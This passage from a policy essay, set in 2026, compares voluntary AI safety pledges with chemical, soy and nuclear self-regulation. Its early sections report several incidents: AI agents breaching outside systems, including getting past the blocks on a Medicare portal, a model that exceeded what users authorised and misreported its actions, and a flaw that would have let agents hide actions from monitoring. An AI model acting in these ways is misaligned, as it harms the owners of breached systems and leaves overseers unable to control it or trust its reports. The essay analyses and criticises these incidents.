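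A second pause followed in September. On the 20th, an experimental OpenAI model that was supposed to be offline got limited access to the internet during training. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a standard for its most serious alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this alert was in that class, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

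OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training on 1 October and announced this three weeks later. By then, it had blocked these models' internet access and used teams of agents to search for ways out.

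### A model held back

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and showed more of this deceptive behaviour than its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that work on safety and alignment involves a trade-off. The model had become more persistent with difficult tasks, but that also made it more likely to continue when it should have stopped.

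OpenAI made a sacrifice by abandoning a finished model, and no law is known to have required it. The company also had a commercial reason, since businesses don't want software that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. After a short delay of seven weeks, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, just before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

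### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic also paused some of its work after its models entered other organisations' systems during badly configured tests. On 31 August it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks while it improved security. According to Axios, it had said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The two positions are compatible, because suspending certain training environments is a much smaller step than stopping work on a model.

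Before 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to make the model safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, so Anthropic would no longer pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This is the free-riding problem from a participant's point of view, and a soy trader considering whether to stay in the moratorium alone could have argued much the same. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise. Outsiders who relied on that promise now know that the company can withdraw it when competition gets harder.

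The new policy drops the pledge and relies more on disclosure, with regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and a published plan for improving safety. These may be useful, but publishing reports doesn't commit a company to stop. OpenAI had made its framework more flexible in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

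OpenAI kept an option to relax its rules but paused anyway. Anthropic weakened its pledge, then suspended some of its own training six months later. Their written policies alone would have been a poor guide to what either company did that summer.

### Who found the incidents, and who told whom

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a breach a few days earlier. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI then searched its records for other cases, and by late October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

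In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines got past the blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The following dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which took them from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November.

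| Australian date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| **By 12 August** | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| **11 September** | Services Australia noticed the email | 84 |
| **15 September** | It confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline | 88 |
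| **19 September** | The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |
| **24 September** | The Prime Minister made it public | 97 |

(It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in, which is why some reports count 84 days before the email.)

OpenAI's delay in finding the breach is easier to excuse than its delay in reporting it, since its review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. But after recording the incident, it waited at least 29 days to tell the government about a flaw in a government website that a criminal could also have found. It then wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Altman had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

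The government was slow too, taking nine days to pass the news from Services Australia to the Prime Minister's office. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government had not detected the breach itself and that an inquiry will examine why. The inquiry will also consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers considered the actual harm relatively minor.

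After journalists reported further incidents, OpenAI promised to set disclosure standards, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It published them on 16 September with six incident reports, none of which covered Medicare. Under these standards, it aims to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a little investigation within 12. If an incident affects another organisation, OpenAI promises only a first notice "as soon as possible". Waiting to publicise a flaw until its owner has fixed it is reasonable, but this doesn't justify delay in warning the owner privately.

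The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. Suppose two developers have each had 100 incidents. One searches all its records and reports 100, while the other searches a tenth of them and reports ten. The second developer appears ten times safer. If governments then threaten to prosecute the first, other developers have less reason to search. The EPA's leniency towards firms that reported their own violations addressed the same problem.

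Outside tests depend less on a company's willingness to look for failures in its own models. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two were by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute did not rely on either company to report its own failures, but we can't use these counts to rank the companies unless the models faced the same tests equally often.

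### What now stands behind the promises

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of each company's board would read the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

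President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* says the accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and does not name the auditors. A federal order from June had already set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

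The companies have since accepted some deadlines. After a meeting in early December, the White House said that the companies would form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). They also committed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committee review compliance by then. Outsiders will be able to check whether each company has an auditor, but will find it harder to tell whether the audits are honest, because each company will hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform.

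AI companies still face the threat of legal action. The White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts says it expects the agency to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. This could reveal the kind of internal evidence that outsiders took decades to obtain from DuPont.

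In September Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In a pilot review with such access at OpenAI earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

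State laws have begun to make some of the promises legally binding. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it, so the law would not stop a company from dropping a pledge as Anthropic did. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, but the definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a case like the Medicare breach might not qualify.

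New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Counted from 12 August, that deadline would have passed 26 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But the reports go to the state, so a victim elsewhere might still have to wait for a warning. Lawmakers in Illinois and California have also taken up outside audits of AI developers.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act already required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and test a model itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's own test results.

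## How far the environmental evidence applies to AI

Researchers could judge the chemical codes by pounds of toxic releases and the soy pact by hectares of forest. The harms that AI developers promise to prevent are harder to count, and the worst have never happened. Several writers have still compared AI with older industries. They disagree about how much voluntary action can achieve, but most want a government to back it.

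### What earlier comparisons concluded

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who works on AI risk, began commissioning case studies of standards in other fields to help people design standards for AI. He received several dozen, including one by Kevin Frazier on the Forest Stewardship Council. Another, von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, covers the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Von Knebel cites the studies that found no benefit for emissions, but still thinks the programme probably improved safety indirectly, by spreading know-how and changing company culture.

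Von Knebel suggests starting AI standards early, even if they are weak, because the chemical codes became stricter over time. Von Knebel also suggests focusing the standards on the few most influential developers, with an especially responsible one setting the example. DuPont is a reason to doubt the idea of relying on one company to set the example. It was the kind of large, respected company that could lead an industry's efforts, but it was hiding what it knew about PFOA. Von Knebel also calls Responsible Care successful because most companies joined, but companies can join a programme without changing what they do.

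The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) looked for occasions when private actors worked together to make a technology safer, and found only six that resembled AI. In one, physicists tried from 1939 to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany. In another, biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. Such efforts were more likely when the danger was obvious, the government seemed ready to step in and the field was small. Support from respected scientists, and from journals or large customers, also helped. These conditions help explain why self-governance starts, but not whether it reduces harm.

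Two papers on AI policy conclude that self-regulation is not enough. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, call it an important first step that can help prepare for legislation. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give three reasons not to rely on it. The first two are that market pressure leads developers to spend too little on safety and that other people bear much of the harm from an accident. The third, that democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology that may transform society, would apply even if every company kept its promises.

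The second reason is that a developer may not have enough money to pay for the damage it causes, which resembles the problem with coal companies that guaranteed their own cleanup. If a developer worth $500 billion causes $2 trillion of damage, its victims can recover at most a quarter of their losses. The threat of lawsuits then gives the company too little reason to be careful, even if the courts are fair.

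Reicin is more hopeful. In *Industry Self-Regulation*, he argues that an industry can write rules for AI faster than a government can and fit them more closely to the market. He has a professional interest in the idea, since he runs BBB National Programs, an American non-profit that operates self-regulation schemes. But he sets demanding conditions, quoting a former federal trade commissioner who said that successful schemes need active monitoring, effective enforcement and enough independence from the industry. Responsible Care in the 1990s would have failed all three. He also cites research suggesting that self-regulation may work best alongside a credible threat of government rules.

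In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) argue for private, voluntary standards that companies and outsiders develop together in an open process. Their approach is more demanding than a safety framework that a developer writes alone. They call it the most promising "second-best" approach because practical constraints put ideal governance out of reach, and they point to the success of standards for earlier digital technologies.

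That record may not carry over to safety. Many digital standards exist so that one company's product will work with another's. Companies have a selfish reason to follow these standards, because few people can use a product that doesn't meet them. But a developer that skips an expensive safety test can still sell its model, and may sell it sooner.

### The conditions compared

The older cases differed in ways that affected how well they worked, and AI doesn't closely match any of them.

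| | Responsible Care | Soy pact | Nuclear operators (INPO) | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can outsiders measure the harm?** | Partly, from releases that plants report | Yes, by satellite | Partly, from unplanned shutdowns | Partly, from tests and incidents, but not the risk of catastrophe |
| **Is there a credible regulatory threat?** | Yes, after Bhopal | Some forest law, but one state penalised joining | Yes, the regulator can close a plant | Yes in Europe and some American states, unclear in Washington |
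| **How many firms are there?** | About 180 members | Traders that together bought 90% of the crop | Every American nuclear operator | A few leaders, with others close behind |
| **Can members be punished?** | In theory, by expulsion | Farmers lost their buyers, traders risked losing customers | Yes, by peers, the insurer and the regulator | Hardly by one another, increasingly by law |
| **What does leaving cost?** | Membership of the trade association | Customers at first, but by 2026 staying cost tax benefits | Insurance | Some reputation |
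| **Can the harm be reversed?** | Some of it, but not deaths or lasting pollution | Only slowly, if forest regrows | Not after a large release of radiation | Not once a dangerous model has leaked |

The regulatory threat to AI developers has changed quickly. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues wrote that the only remaining question was how governments would regulate the most advanced AI, citing among their examples a US executive order that required developers to report on very large models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists that order as revoked, while the European Union's AI Act is in force. California and New York have also passed laws, and the White House has considered making its voluntary accord binding. A developer that sells in Europe therefore faces a real threat, but one that considers only US federal policy may think it can wait.

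AI companies have no association that can discipline them the way INPO disciplines nuclear operators. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum might become one but has "a very long way to go". Operators who left INPO would lose their insurance, whereas Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without having to pay anyone or give up a membership.

A developer may face more legal risk if it breaks a promise quietly than if it drops the promise openly. Reicin points out that the law against misleading advertising already covers what companies say about how they govern their AI. A regulator can act if a developer stops running a certain test but keeps advertising it, whereas a developer that announces it will no longer run the test has told the truth. This law can make developers more honest about their precautions without improving the precautions themselves.

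An AI company can withdraw a faulty model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model's weights once other people have copied them. After Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues. A leaked model is therefore more like PFOA in a river, which a company can't take back, than soy in a warehouse.

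### Disasters too rare to count

King and Lenox could compare thousands of chemical plants because every plant reported its releases every year. An AI catastrophe might happen once in a century or never, so there is no yearly figure to compare. If developers' promises cut the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the promises would be very valuable. But the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 90% to 95%, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the promises had worked.

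The nuclear industry had the same problem and partly solved it by counting smaller failures. Unplanned reactor shutdowns were common enough for outsiders to see the rate fall, but the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant nearly failed while the industry's figures looked good. For AI, researchers can count how often models exceed their instructions in tests or break into other people's systems. These counts are useful only if the small failures have the same causes as the large ones would. A model that rarely breaks rules in tests might still help someone make a biological weapon, because it would be doing what its user asked.

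Outsiders can also miss the danger in the model itself. Anderljung and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in training and that developers may not detect them before release. A model can also become more capable after training, when somebody gives it tools or lets it spend longer on each problem. In Ansari's example, an ability that normally takes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations of training might need only 10<sup>24</sup>, a hundredth as many, if the model can make repeated attempts. A safety test done at release may therefore understate what the model can do a year later.

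Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models in use, and considers how each would work under national law, international agreement, industry self-regulation and rules set by cloud companies and online marketplaces. Major companies already sell or use the basic technology for 15 of the 20. But the ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates, since it could, for example, lie about which model it is running. This is a serious weakness in self-regulation, where companies usually run the checks on themselves. Volkswagen's engine software shows that even an accurate test gives no protection if the firm can decide what gets tested. The ratings are also one researcher's judgement, although a second person rated seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

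### Fast competitors in several countries

A chemical company that spent more than its rivals on cutting air pollution might lose some profit each year, but an AI developer that delays a model may fear losing its place in the market for good. Schuett and colleagues note that companies may sacrifice safety if they think the winner will take everything, and Trout describes the competition among developers as a race for survival.

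Rivals have caught up with leading AI companies quickly before. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had developed a better model, Gopher, by that December, according to Anderljung and colleagues. In 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate it, although later work found that such imitations fell short of the original. A company that paused for a year could reasonably expect to lose its lead.

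Rules written by the AI industry would also have to change quickly. Von Knebel quotes advice from the chemical industry that a programme like Responsible Care needs re-evaluating every five to seven years, and reports that the American association let its own programme stagnate in the late 1990s. An AI programme that started with GPT-3 and had its first review six years later would have gone unreviewed while AI advanced from a model that wrote text to agents that broke into Hugging Face.

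International competition is a problem for both voluntary promises and national laws. A developer abroad need not join a voluntary promise, and if one country forbids a model, customers elsewhere can use a foreign one, just as cattle from cleared land can go to buyers who don't care where they came from. Voluntary codes have one advantage, which is that companies can adopt them across borders without a treaty. Von Knebel reports that chemical associations in nearly 70 countries have signed up to Responsible Care. This shows that a code can spread easily, but because signing up committed the associations to little, it is little evidence that a code would restrain a race between AI developers.

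More competitors also mean more chances for an honest mistake. Trout applies what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, in which well-meaning people each decide alone whether to do something that might harm everyone, and one person's misjudgement is enough to cause the harm. If five developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases such a model is about 23%. With 15 developers it is about 54%. To reduce this risk, the companies would have to share what they know or let somebody else check their judgement.

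### Few firms and a shared reputation

Other features of the AI industry make self-regulation look more promising than it was for chemicals. Olson expected small groups to cooperate more easily than large ones, and only a few companies train the most capable models. These companies can watch one another more closely than the chemical association could watch its 180 members. A leading developer would also bear a large share of the loss if the public stopped trusting the industry, so it has more reason to pay for precautions than a small solvent maker did.

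Trout expects an AI disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island to damage every developer. Nuclear accidents hurt the industry well beyond the plants involved. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, almost all of Japan's reactors closed for several years, and opposition to nuclear power grew as far away as Germany and Switzerland. AI companies that expect a similar reaction should want to prevent one another's accidents.

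AI companies share a reputation less when it comes to everyday faults. Trout points out that consumers can read reviews and published tests of how often each AI product makes things up, so a company with a reliable product can get the credit for it. Their reputations are likely to be tied together mainly by a rare disaster. Free riding is most tempting with that kind of risk, because a careless developer keeps all the profit from releasing early but shares the public's anger with its rivals.

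A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that other nuclear operators then pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did. Fear for their shared reputation led nuclear operators to police themselves, which probably made reactors safer, but it also led them to keep evidence from the public.

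Another possible reason to trust developers is their expertise. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that regulators have limited knowledge and limited access to information. But they also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, so they don't conclude that developers should regulate themselves. DuPont's toxicologists were experts on PFOA, and the company used their knowledge mainly to protect itself. A company's expertise helps the public only if outsiders can find out what its experts think.

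Some people at AI companies have argued for binding rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* had six lead authors, three of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, although Anderljung and colleagues say they were not speaking for their employers. A developer that wants to be careful but fears falling behind its rivals could gain from a law that slows everyone equally. Still, a company's public support for regulation is weak evidence that it will behave well without it, because a large developer might also welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

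Trout proposes strengthening the shared interest with a law that would require the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a company they own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want the insurer to inspect them. The insurer could also pay for safety research that no single company would fund because its rivals would benefit too.

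Trout's job gives him an interest in this proposal, and the nuclear record supports only part of it. Three Mile Island's operator had liability insurance from a conventional insurer at the time of the accident. Trout suggests that this shows the advantage of an industry-owned insurer, like the one linked to INPO. He also doubts that shared liability would be enough by itself. In 1975 Congress began requiring nuclear operators to share the cost of a very large accident, but they pay only after it has happened, and the Three Mile Island meltdown came four years later. The inspections and the regulator probably mattered more than the insurance.

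### When governments fail too

Defenders of self-regulation can reply that governments also have a poor record. EPA knew little about PFOA for decades, Wyoming accepted guarantees from coal companies that it could not safely enforce, and doubling inspections in Gujarat barely improved compliance. If regulators struggle with industrial pollution, they may do worse with AI models that even the developers don't fully understand.

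This is a good reason not to compare real self-regulation with a perfect law. But the evidence on air pollution does not suggest that laws and self-regulation fail equally often. Shapiro and Walker attributed most of the fall in American factories' emissions to regulation, while studies of the voluntary 33/50 programme produced conflicting results on whether it had any effect.

Schuett and colleagues offer a way to regulate AI without much expertise at first. A law could require developers to find and control dangerous abilities but let them choose how. If the law named a particular test, developers might train their models to pass it, and the rule would soon become useless. Regulators and outside experts would judge whether each company had done enough, which is easier than writing detailed instructions in advance. Regulators could add more specific rules as they learn what works. But broad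 principles are harder to enforce, so this approach depends on governments hiring capable people quickly.

Self-regulation and government regulation both often fail because outsiders don't know what the company knows. Anderljung and colleagues recommend disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers. These would help regulators, and would also help customers, insurers and rival developers hold a company to its voluntary promises. A government that isn't ready to set safety limits could still require disclosure.

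### From weak standards to law

A weak standard might give legislators something to build on, or it might persuade them that they don't need to act. The chemical industry provides evidence for both. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, the American association added a Security Code to Responsible Care. Members had to sort their plants into four levels of risk, work out how an attacker might exploit each one and fix the weaknesses. Von Knebel describes how a later federal programme adopted similar risk levels and the same kind of assessment. The programme used government inspectors, whereas the code had relied on outside verifiers such as firefighters and insurance auditors.

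On the other side, von Knebel quotes a study that found "strong evidence of regulatory relief" for members of Responsible Care. Officials inspected them less often than non-members, and possibly less strictly. Vidovic and colleagues' raw figures suggested the opposite, but those figures were not adjusted for members' heavier pollution. Von Knebel acknowledges that inspectors may have been rewarding members for real improvements, but this is harder to accept because researchers have not found that membership reduced pollution.

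Laws eventually covered most of what was in the Responsible Care code, so the programme didn't prevent regulation. It may have delayed some laws, because legislators who saw a code in place might have waited a few years. Nobody can observe what they would have done without one.

Center on Long-Term Risk found that governments usually step in after an industry first tries to regulate itself, and turn its rules into official ones. The official version is sometimes weaker. After makers of synthetic DNA agreed on standards for screening suspicious orders, the US health department published a document weaker than either of the industry's own standards. Studies of such cases also have a selection problem. A researcher who traces a law back to its origins may find an industry code, but if a code satisfied legislators and they never wrote a law, there is little to find.

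AI companies were already publishing safety frameworks when California made them compulsory for large developers. This supports the view that voluntary standards can lead to law, although the companies still write most of the frameworks' content. Anderljung and colleagues note that European product-safety law has worked similarly since the 1980s, with legislation setting the goals and technical standards supplying the details.

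Early standards are probably most useful when they produce methods and records that a regulator can take over, as the Security Code did. A vague promise provides neither, but it can make the public feel safer. Von Knebel recognises this danger, yet argues that weak AI standards are worth having because public opinion matters less for AI than it did for chemicals. That seems doubtful now, because Trout describes the public as generally pessimistic about AI, and a company that fears a backlash has a reason to prefer standards that look better than they are.

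### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Developers that fear losing ground by pausing alone could agree to slow down together, but competition law makes this risky. Trout lists competition law among the obstacles to cooperation between AI companies, along with a lack of trust and different views of the danger.

Some kinds of cooperation are much less likely to break competition law than others. Companies that warn one another about a security flaw, or develop a common test for dangerous abilities, still compete on price, quality and speed. An agreement not to train a larger model before a certain date is closer to an agreement to limit production, which regulators treat with great suspicion. Brazil's competition authority investigated the soy traders as a suspected cartel even though their pact was meant to protect forests.

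American courts have also rejected public safety as a justification for limiting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that an industry that thinks competition itself is harmful should ask Congress for an exemption. An AI company could argue that a short pause for a specific safety test would limit competition less than the engineers' ban did, but it could not be sure of winning.

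This suspicion is reasonable. The largest developers could use a joint pause to protect their lead, keep prices high or set conditions that a new company couldn't meet. An agreement that improved safety might also do all of these things, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety was the main purpose.

The law does not stop a company from pausing on its own, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026, or a government from ordering every developer to meet the same safety requirement before training continues. Trout thinks a government-backed insurer could also protect developers from antitrust claims when they cooperate on safety practices. Whether that protection would cover an agreement to limit the pace of development would depend on how legislators wrote it.
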